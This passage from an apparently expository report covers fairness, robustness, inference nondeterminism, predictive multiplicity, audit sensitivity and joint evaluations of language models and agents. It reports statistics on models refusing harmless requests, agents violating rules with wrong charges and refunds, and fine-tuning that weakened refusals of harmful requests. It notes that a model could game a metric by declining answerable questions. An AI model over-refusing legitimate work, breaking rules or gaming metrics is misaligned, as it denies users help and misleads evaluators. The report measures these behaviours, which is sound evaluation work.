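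Tran and colleagues reduced the loss of robustness that fairness causes by limiting how much any single mistake can count during training. Under the usual measures of error, a few badly misclassified cases can move the decision boundary a long way toward the other group. Fair models trained with the limit made fewer errors under attack than fair models trained without it.

The most successful approach to fairness across hospitals in the X-ray study was to remove patients' demographic information from the model's internal representation of the image. Models can infer age, sex and race from an X-ray and use them as shortcuts to a diagnosis, and a shortcut that works in one hospital may fail in another. Of the six training methods, one designed to remove this information had the smallest average fairness gaps on outside data. Choosing the model that retained the least demographic information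 also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston.

For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, in line with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Removing demographic information can also be a mistake when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

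## Reproducibility against the other three criteria

Making a system more reproducible rarely makes it less fair or less robust, but it usually requires slower computing, more training data or leaving more cases for a person to decide. Without reproducibility, a measured fairness gap may be due mostly to the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and two equally good models may treat the same person differently.

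### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and choosing one. At temperature zero it takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. The scores vary slightly, though, because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds up to 101.

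The order in which numbers are added can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. As Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun*, a graphics processor (GPU) may split one request's sum between two of its units when the batch is small, to keep both units busy. When the batch is large, each unit handles whole sums. Other users' requests can therefore change the last few digits of a request's token scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text depends on that choice.

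In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) identified varying batch size as the main cause of different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. A common explanation had been that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. In their test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When they replaced the GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix raised the time for a speed test from 26 to 42 seconds.

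### The cost of identical answers

Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the fix into SGLang, a program for serving language models. The average slowdown was 34% with two of the three versions they tested and 45–55% with the third. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs before the fix and only one after it. Users can also set a seed to get the same answer to the same prompt each time, even when the temperature is above zero. LMSYS still recommended the slower mode mainly for debugging.

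The slowdown can affect people who don't need reproducible answers. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests together. When only one of them required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and total speed fell by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slow fixed-order programs by keeping the batch the same size. Their system reads each prompt on its own, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests while it generates the answers. This works because most standard GPU programs give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds in ordinary use, 88.4 with the fixed-order programs and 32.6 with their system. The guarantee of identical results doesn't extend to a different type of GPU, software version or number format.

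A setting labeled "deterministic" may also fail on a particular model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four such configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some mismatches in every type of test, and one matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The tests compared every digit of the scores, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the wording of the answer. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program with a computer-checked proof of consistency. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes, though slower than the ordinary ones.

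Accuracy scores are harder to compare when a model's answers vary between runs. Zhao and colleagues cite research that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores across repeated runs of hosted models, even with settings that should have given identical results. A single run could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

Giving identical answers on every run makes an evaluation easier to repeat, but it does not make the system more accurate or robust. For example, suppose an agent solves each task in four out of five runs. If its developer fixes the seed, the agent will solve the same tasks every time, about 80% of them, and its outcome consistency will rise from 0.36 to 1. But if rewording a task has the same effect as drawing a new seed, the agent will solve only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks under both the old and the new wording. An evaluator should therefore test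 several seeds even when the deployed system will use only one.

### Models that disagree about the same person

Developers can make training repeatable too. LMSYS reports that two training runs of a language model produced identical learning curves. But the developer still has to choose a seed, and a different one might have produced an equally accurate model that made different decisions about some people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it remains when the seed is fixed, although repeated runs no longer reveal it.

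Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate self-consistency by training B models on random resamples of the same data. If B₁ models flag a person and B₀ do not, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)].

The fraction is the share of model pairs that disagree about the person. If 7 of 10 models flag someone, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

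Researchers trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means more than 18% of the models disagreed with the majority about them. For nearly a quarter of people it was about 0.5, so their label was effectively a coin toss. The distribution of self-consistency was almost the same across racial groups, and the average gaps in error rates were small, so an evaluator who looked only at fairness gaps would have missed how arbitrary many of the labels were.

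Retraining can also change the fairness gap. Suppose five retrained models have gaps of 9, −5, 4, −3 and 5 points, where a minus sign means that the other group does worse. The average is only 2 points. A researcher who trained only the first model would report a serious gap. If they then applied a correction and retrained, they could credit the correction with a change that was due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues found this pattern on most of the standard datasets in fairness research. The error rates of individual models differed widely between groups, but the averages across models were nearly equal in almost every task without any fairness correction. On COMPAS, one type of model had an average false positive rate of 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. The pattern also held on two sets of mortgage records, with about 244,000 and 577,000 applications, so small samples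 don't fully explain it.

These results concern models that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't refute ProPublica's findings about the COMPAS tool. They also describe the average result of a training procedure, but an organization usually deploys one model, and if it deploys the one with the 9-point gap, people will be subject to that gap rather than the average.

Part of the variation comes from the order in which a model sees its training data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on census records to predict income, and measured the gap in error rates between men and women after each pass through the data. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different starting weights, the gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04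 when the runs had the same starting weights but different data orders. Overall performance varied much less than fairness did.

Predictions were least stable for the smallest groups. Those for high-earning women, the rarest group in the data, changed during training almost twice as often as those for any other group. Ganesh and colleagues reduced the fairness gap about as well as established correction methods did by reordering the data for one final pass, so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. A different order widened the gap with little effect on overall performance. A developer could exploit this by reporting whichever version scored best. But evaluators can estimate how much the gap varies across training runs from a single run, because the gaps after successive passes in one run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps across separate runs.

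### Stability in medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied how often such disagreements affect patients. They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, with 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. The 50 models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, differences in accuracy were within the margin of error for all but two models.

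The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. This measure is strict because a single disagreeing model makes an image count as unstable. The ultrasound dataset was also small, with 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, accuracies up to 16 points apart could still be statistically indistinguishable.

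Accuracy and retraining stability tended to improve together. Two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases. When the researchers used a larger network on eye scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 9.9 points. On the three datasets where the larger network changed accuracy by less than one point, stability hardly changed either.

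A developer can reduce the remaining disagreement by training several models and letting the system decide only when they agree. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, this generally made predictions more stable and more accurate, but it left some patients without an automated result. It also missed errors that all the models shared, which were common on chest X-rays.

If a system made decisions only where self-consistency was at least 0.75, it would leave almost half of the people in Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS test undecided. On an older set of census records, the same rule cut the error rate from 17% to 8% among the people the system classified, but it would have misclassified close to 40% of the rest. It also left men unclassified more often than women. An accuracy score for such a system is therefore incomplete without the share of undecided cases in each group.

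### Replicable learning

A developer can also try to use a training procedure that produces the same model from different data, instead of combining models that disagree. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) study algorithms that, with high probability, return exactly the same result from two separate samples of one population, provided both runs use the same random seed. The chance that the two results differ is ρ.

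Rounding to a shared grid shows how this is possible. Suppose two laboratories estimate the same average and get 0.512 and 0.518. Each rounds its estimate to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, whose position is set by the shared random seed. Their answers differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the two estimates, which happens with probability 0.006/0.1 = 6%. Lowering this to 0.6% would require estimates ten times closer together, which takes about 100 times as much data. With a fixed amount of data, reproducibility and accuracy conflict, because a coarser grid makes the laboratories agree more often but makes their answers less accurate.

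Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a developer can make any algorithm that relies only on averages of this kind replicable with what they call a "modest increase" in data. The amount of data grows roughly with 1/ρ², where ρ is the target chance of different results. Leaving constants aside, a 10% chance takes about 100 times as much data, and a 1% chance takes about 10,000 times as much.

For some simple tasks, such as learning a single cut-off on a continuous scale, full replicability is impossible. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, therefore require only that two models agree about any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Developers can meet this weaker requirement for a much wider range of tasks, but the amount of data they need still grows almost as fast as 1/ρ². *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) lets the two models disagree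 about a small share of people. One of its algorithms, for tasks where a perfect classifier exists, also needs data in proportion to 1/ρ².

### Audits of an unchanged model

A second auditor who uses different hardware or number formats may get different results, even if nobody has retrained the model. Zhang and Chu measured this by changing how the computer did the arithmetic while keeping the model, records, cut-off and audit code fixed. They used public data on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. The table shows the results for a language model with 4 billion parameters, which made 204,204 decisions under each configuration. The reference configuration used 64-bit arithmetic.

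| Configuration on one type of GPU | Decisions that differed from the reference | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | $42.49 |
| 32-bit with shortened inputs (TF32) | 41 | $9.81 |
| 16-bit, Transformers library | 586 | $5.63 |
| 16-bit, vLLM server | 448 | $12.93 |
| 8-bit, vLLM server | 3,654 | $12.40 |

Full 32-bit arithmetic also changed no decisions on two other types of GPU. Rounding error changes a decision only if it moves a person's score across the cut-off, so the people affected usually have scores close to it. Shortening the inputs changed 39 decisions on a second GPU, but many of these affected different people.

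These small changes in arithmetic altered none of the verdicts in the planned, unweighted tests. When Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent the population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to just above the pass threshold of 0.05. The 8-bit and 16-bit configurations, which can also change the software and round the model's weights, had larger effects.

The clearest case was the employment audit described earlier. A larger model failed it in 32-bit arithmetic but passed in 8-bit, where it selected more people. The next table shows the gaps between men and women under three ways of analyzing the results.

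| Analysis | Selection-rate gap, 32-bit → 8-bit | Error-rate gap, 32-bit → 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 0.0567 (fail) → 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0515 (fail) → 0.0394 (pass) |
| Same number of people selected | 0.0567 (fail) → 0.0541 (fail) | 0.0515 (fail) → 0.0481 (pass) |
| Weighted to the population | 0.0550 (fail) → 0.0478 (pass) | 0.0353 (pass) → 0.0271 (pass) |

Only the first change, from 0.0567 to 0.0417, was larger than sampling error could easily explain. It nearly disappears when both versions select the same number of people, so it isn't evidence that the 8-bit version is fairer. No configuration in the study changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule for selection rates.

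Across the smaller language model and two kinds of conventional model, the 8-bit and 16-bit configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already within sampling error of the pass mark, and none of the other 43. Retraining one of the conventional models with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts. An auditor should therefore worry more about sample size and retraining than about small differences in arithmetic.

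Changing the configuration can still affect individuals when the verdict stays the same. On the hospital records, the 8-bit configuration changed 822 of the small model's 19,938 decisions. Even if each version flagged exactly 10% of hospital stays, 232 of the flagged stays would differ. The model predicted readmission only slightly better than chance, so these numbers show how sensitive its decisions are to the configuration, not that patients would be harmed.

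Full 32-bit arithmetic is a useful check, but an audit that uses only this configuration may not describe a system that runs in 8-bit. If the verdict depends on the configuration, Zhang and Chu recommend auditing the deployed one or narrowing the set of configurations that the company may use. The auditor should also declare the permitted configurations in advance, which stops a company from choosing whichever one passes.

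### The case for some randomness

A perfectly consistent system repeats its mistakes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all use the same perfectly consistent model, the chance is 20%, although each employer's accuracy is unchanged. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture.

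Cohen and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgments would. They also cite more mixed results from Peng and Garg (2024), who found that monoculture can help applicants identify suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk of rejection.

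One reply is that reproducibility doesn't require every employer to use the same model. A replicable algorithm gives the same result for the same seed, but the employers can use different seeds. Cohen and colleagues proved that if such an algorithm misclassifies a person with probability q, which must be below one half, the chance that k models with independent seeds all do so is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

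for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible training samples. With q = 10%, ρ = 1% and five employers, the limit is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Reaching that level of replicability takes a great deal of data, though. If the employers don't need replicability for another reason, it is cheaper to train each model on a separate sample, which takes five times as much data and lowers the chance to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

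Retraining a model with new random seeds cannot make up for information missing from the training data. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career path, a sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. If the group is missing, every model trained on that sample may reject its members.

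Randomness can also be fairer when there are more applicants of about equal suitability than places. If a training program has 10 places left and 20 applicants whose estimated chances of success are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, choosing the ten highest estimates instead of drawing lots would produce only about 0.05 more successes on average. But if the same 20 people applied to five such programs that all used this ranking, the bottom ten would get no offers, whereas five lotteries would give each applicant a 97% chance of at least one. The estimates are also unlikely to be accurate to within a percentage point, so a retrained model could easily rank these applicants differently.

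This argument applies only to applicants whose prospects are close. If ten of them had an 80% chance of success and ten had a 20% chance, a lottery would produce three fewer successes than the ranking. Relying on whichever model the developer happened to train is a poor substitute for a lottery, because applicants don't have equal odds of being selected and the predictions may be least stable for small groups. A deliberate lottery can give everyone in the near-equal group the same chance.

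An organization that makes a decision by random draw can commit to a seed and record it before seeing the applicants. This prevents an official from repeating the draw until a favored applicant wins, and it lets an auditor check the decision by rerunning the draw and getting the same result.

Randomness is less useful when the question has a correct answer and no one is competing for a place. A patient gains nothing from a diagnosis that depends on a random seed, and Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) describe a similar distinction by Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025), who prefer consistency for factual questions or a single decision-maker, and diversity for value judgments or several decision-makers. Hiring and lending often fall into the second category, where ordinary data preparation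 can unintentionally reduce diversity. In experiments on income prediction, the method for filling in missing values changed the share of people about whom equally good models disagreed from 14% to 24%.

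## What joint evaluations of language models and agents have found

When evaluators compare many language models, the more accurate ones usually score higher on robustness and fairness too. Run-to-run consistency has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Models that resist misuse better tend to refuse more harmless requests. In tests that retrain or compress a single model, some of its scores often improve while others get worse, so these patterns don't predict what happens when a developer changes one model.

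### HELM's grid of tasks and measures

Developers had been testing their language models on different tasks, so *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called HELM. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of HELM's 16 main tasks, which include answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. HELM raised this to 96% for 30 models from 12 organizations, and gave every model the same prompts.

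The evaluators used seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. These did not include run-to-run consistency. With 16 tasks, there were 112 possible pairs of task and measure, and the evaluators covered 98. Most of the pairs they left out would have been meaningless, such as toxicity in a task where the model only picks an answer.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had been trained to follow instructions, came first on all three. One exception was a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which was the third most accurate on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the evaluators made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors.

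HELM's scoring method produces part of this correlation. Its robustness score is accuracy on altered questions, based on the worst result across several alterations. Its main fairness score is calculated the same way, with alterations such as rewriting a question in African American English or changing the gender of the people in it. A model that can't answer the original question therefore usually loses credit for accuracy, robustness and fairness. The table shows the effect for two invented models, with one alteration of each kind.

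| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy with typing errors (HELM's robustness score) | 64% | 48% |
| Share of the original accuracy that survives typing errors | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy in the other dialect (HELM's fairness score) | 70% | 50% |
| Gap between the two dialects | 10 points | 0 points |

HELM would rank model A first on accuracy, robustness and fairness. An evaluator who used the robustness ratio and the fairness gap would rank model B first on robustness and fairness. HELM's scores are useful for estimating how many questions a model will get right under difficult conditions, but they can't show whether more accurate models lose less accuracy when conditions change.

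Liang and colleagues also compared groups directly where the data recorded which group a text came from. Meta's OPT was the best model at predicting tweets, but it needed 40% more bits to encode each byte of African American English than of White English. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one test of common sense but better calibrated on a test of school science.

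### Two years of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, which HELM left out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds or new bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

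The table summarizes the tests behind the twelve metrics, which don't cover fairness.

| Property | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it | Low for all models |
| Consistency of actions and cost | The same five runs | Similar kinds of action, but in varying order and at widely varying cost |
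| Robustness to rewording | Five paraphrases of each task | Large differences between models |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | Tool failures with a probability of 20%; renamed or reformatted data fields | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Calibration | The agent rated its confidence after each task | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination between successes and failures | The same ratings | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
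| Compliance with rules, and harm from violations | A language model checked the records of each task | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. It leaves out rule violations because an average could make an agent look reliable if it behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic damage 1% of the time. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

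Larger models were usually better calibrated and more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time, because the formula for outcome consistency gives a task the top score if the agent always fails it. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task scores 0.81. If that chance rises to 50%, the score falls to 0, and it returns to 0.81 only when the chance reaches 95%.

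Two agents with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can differ in consistency, as the steady and erratic agents do. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough model will also be reliable. According to the study, an agent with 100% accuracy would indeed be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated, but current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

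The objection is partly right, because high enough accuracy guarantees high consistency. For a given accuracy a, outcome consistency is lowest when an agent has the same chance of success on every task, so the agent must score at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because an agent that solves 99% of tasks as written could still fail many of them after someone rewords the instructions.

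The study lists limits to its evidence. The tests covered two benchmarks with one set of agent software for each, relied on a language model to detect violations, and used metrics that other researchers might replace. Running models at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they are in use. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary on the group's website, adds that an agent can be reliable in open-ended work and unreliable in structured customer service, or the reverse.

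The small number of airline tasks is also a problem. With the variances from the hospital example, running 26 tasks five times each would give a standard error of 6.6 points for accuracy on similar tasks. A difference of a few points between two models on τ-bench could easily come from the choice of tasks. The slow trend across 15 models is stronger evidence than any single ranking, although developers have released more capable models since the study.

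### Over-refusal and resistance to misuse

Evaluators measure how often a language model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused every request would never help anyone do harm but would be useless. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 121 models as part of a set of 46 tests. The tests produce nine scores from 0 to 100, including ones for factual answers, fairness, privacy, robustness to altered text, and resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards.

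Models that resisted misuse better tended to answer fewer harmless requests. The correlation between the two scores was moderate, at −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20), so one score accounts for about 15% of the variance in the other. The interval may be too narrow because it was calculated as if related models were independent. For example, five of the 20 highest-ranked models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and all five have nearly the same pair of scores.

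Results for individual models show that the conflict is often avoidable. The next table uses the models' full names because the model labeled "GPT-5" in the main results was the smaller GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Resists misuse | Answers harmless requests | Does another model in the table beat it on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | No |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 | No |
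| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 94.4 | No |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91.9 | 72.4 | Yes, Qwen3.5 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 67.2 | Yes, all of them except Gemini 3 Flash |

The first four models form the Pareto frontier of this group. A company that uses Claude 3.5 Haiku could improve both scores by switching to GPT-5 mini.

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the evaluator chooses. GPT-oss-120B answered 96% of requests in a test where they were clearly harmless, but only 15% in a test where harmless requests resembled unsafe ones. GPT-4o answered 93% of the requests in the harder test. Resistance to misuse also varied with the kind of attempt. On average, a model scored 47 points higher on the kind it handled best than on the kind it handled worst.

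Deniz and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on how much weight each of the nine scores gets. They reranked the 15 models with the highest unweighted averages, using different weights for different uses. For health care, for example, they gave more weight to factual answers and privacy.

| Intended use | Highest-ranked model | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| General (equal weights) | GPT-5 mini | 7 |
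| Health care | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Writing code | GPT-5 mini | 14 |
| Customer service | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini | 12 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 1 |

GPT-4o's rank changes so much because its scores are uneven. It scored 91.1 for privacy and 51.4 for resisting misuse, while GPT-5 mini scored 69.4 and 90.2. If only these two scores counted, GPT-4o would beat GPT-5 mini whenever privacy had more than 64% of the weight.

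Switching from one of the six sets of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. Because the researchers had chosen these weights themselves, they repeated the exercise with 10,000 random sets. Eight models came first at least once, but the four with the highest unweighted averages came first 82% of the time. The broad division between stronger and weaker models was fairly stable, but the order among the strongest depended on the weights.

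The study ran almost every prompt once, so it can't show whether a model would refuse the same request the next time.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also decline to answer because it doesn't know, which is often better than guessing. To calculate a model's guessing rate, an evaluator takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and finds the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

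Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this rate. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 60%, it answers 24 questions wrongly and declines 16, while a second with a rate of 5% answers 2 wrongly and declines 38. A model could also achieve a low rate by declining questions it would have got right, so the evaluator should report the rate together with accuracy.

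### Comparing models and changing one model

A correlation across models describes how different models compare, but doesn't show what will happen to one model when its developer changes it. Models differ in size, training data and computing power all at once, and those with more of all three tend to do better on most tests. The table shows three invented models before and after a change that makes them more robust.

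| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% → 57% | 40% → 45% |
| Medium | 70% → 67% | 50% → 55% |
| Large | 80% → 77% | 60% → 65% |

The more accurate models are also more robust, both before and after the change, so the correlation across models is perfect. But the change lowers every model's accuracy by three points. A developer who relied on the correlation would wrongly expect accuracy and robustness to rise together.

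A negative correlation can mislead in the same way. The correlation of −0.39 between resisting misuse and answering harmless requests doesn't prove that making a particular model safer must increase over-refusal. It could arise because some companies prefer cautious models and others prefer helpful ones. Both scores rose from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, by 28 points for resisting misuse and by 15 for answering harmless requests.

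Comparing two generations of a model can't isolate the effect of one change, because a company changes many things between them. Deniz and colleagues report that privacy fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and they present this as a decline between generations. But the newer model was GPT-5 mini, so its size could explain part of the difference. To measure the effect of a change, an evaluator has to test the same model before and after the change, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the change with several random seeds.

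### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The largest drop in aiXamine occurred when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the student was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | After distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to text altered to mislead models | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles of writing | 79.4 | 10.0 |
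| Factual answers | 62.0 | 45.8 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| Answers harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the student's training, in which it learned to copy the teacher's text but never received corrections on text it had written itself. They argue that this made the student overconfident, so that a small change in the input could produce a very different answer. In support, they compared the model's internal representations of 50 prompts before and after distillation and found almost no similarity. Another distillation method preserved much more of the original structure. The comparison shows that the training changed the model greatly, but not that overconfidence caused the low scores.

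Another possible explanation for the scores is that the student often failed to give an answer the scoring program could use, perhaps because it reached the 2,048-token response limit while still reasoning. The robustness tests offer two or three options per question, such as whether a review is positive or negative, so random guessing would get between a third and a half of the questions right, far more than 2.6% or 10.0%. Reading a sample of the responses and testing the model on the unaltered questions would help to separate a loss of robustness from a problem with the answer format.

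Distillation doesn't always have this effect. A Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.6 on the test where the Llama model got 2.6. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to match the output probabilities of one with 7 billion. Its robustness score rose from 68.8 to 69.9 and its fairness score from 30.0 to 32.5. These gains are small enough that the experiment needs repeating with other seeds.

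### Fine-tuning for a specialized field

Companies often fine-tune a general model by training it further on material from their own field. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for health care, law and finance, using three random seeds for each combination of model and field. Paramkusham measured truthfulness with questions that tend to attract common false answers, and counted how many of 200 harmful requests each model failed to refuse. The table shows some average results for the two models that usually refused such requests before fine-tuning.

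| Model and field | Truthfulness score, before → after | Harmful requests not refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, health care | 0.531 → 0.462 | 1.5% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 0.531 → 0.523 | 1.5% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, health care | 0.434 → 0.408 | 8.5% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 0.434 → 0.456 | 8.5% → 10.2% |

Fine-tuning on legal texts made Llama slightly more truthful and Gemma slightly less so. Refusals weakened in most cases, usually by a few percentage points. The same procedure can therefore improve truthfulness while weakening refusals in one model, and reduce both in another.

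Attempts to preserve the models' refusals didn't help. One method, mixing examples from a safety dataset into the training material, raised the two models' share of unrefused harmful requests by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Most of the examples were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they may have taught the models to comply. The results also varied greatly between seeds. For Gemma in finance, three training runs that differed only in the seed left 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests unrefused, so a developer who trained only the first version would have thought the method was safe.

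The scoring program caused an even larger false alarm. It looked for phrases such as "I can't" but at first didn't recognize curly apostrophes, so it missed many of Llama's refusals. After legal fine-tuning, Llama seemed to have failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. When Paramkusham corrected the program and rescored the same responses, the figure fell to 10.2%. Even the corrected program only detects refusals, so it would count a useless answer to a harmful request as a failure.

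### Pruning and lower precision

Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Lin and colleagues pruned three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in six ways. Robustness fell in all 18 pruned versions, while the fairness score rose in 12. Across HELM's models, by contrast, the more robust models had also tended to be fairer.

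The most extreme case was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with at least two of every four neighboring weights set to zero. Its robustness score fell from 71.6 to 47.3 and its moral judgment score fell from 81.3 to 59.6, while its fairness score doubled from 36.0 to 72.0.

The pruned model may have scored better on fairness without becoming fairer. Part of the fairness score measures whether a model shows a preference when asked for a subjective choice, so a model too damaged to express a clear preference could score well. Results for intact Llama models are consistent with this explanation. Those with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 70.8, 43.3 and 36.0 on fairness, so the weakest model looked the fairest. An evaluator could check whether a model is fairer by comparing its error rates between groups on a task with correct answers.

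Quantization usually changed the scores less, especially in larger models, but individual scores could still change a lot while their average stayed about the same. When Lin and colleagues stored Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits with a method called AWQ, its robustness score fell by 7.6 points and its fairness score rose by 13.2, but the average of its four scores moved only from 63.2 to 63.3. With GPTQ, another 4-bit method, its robustness score rose by 0.8 points.

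A test of general knowledge can miss such changes too. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, compressed the older model Llama 2 13B to 8, 4 and 3 bits. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU hardly changed at 8 or 4 bits. But at 4 bits, the compression method GPTQ lowered accuracy by more than 10% on text altered to mislead the model, partly because the compressed model gave more answers that didn't match any of the options. The model kept more of its accuracy on this text with AWQ, another compression method.

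Lin and colleagues generally got better results with GPTQ, and Lu and colleagues with AWQ. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither result can be relied on for another system. A company that plans to deploy a compressed model needs to run the full evaluation on the compressed version, with separate scores for robustness and fairness.

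## Turning several scores into one decision

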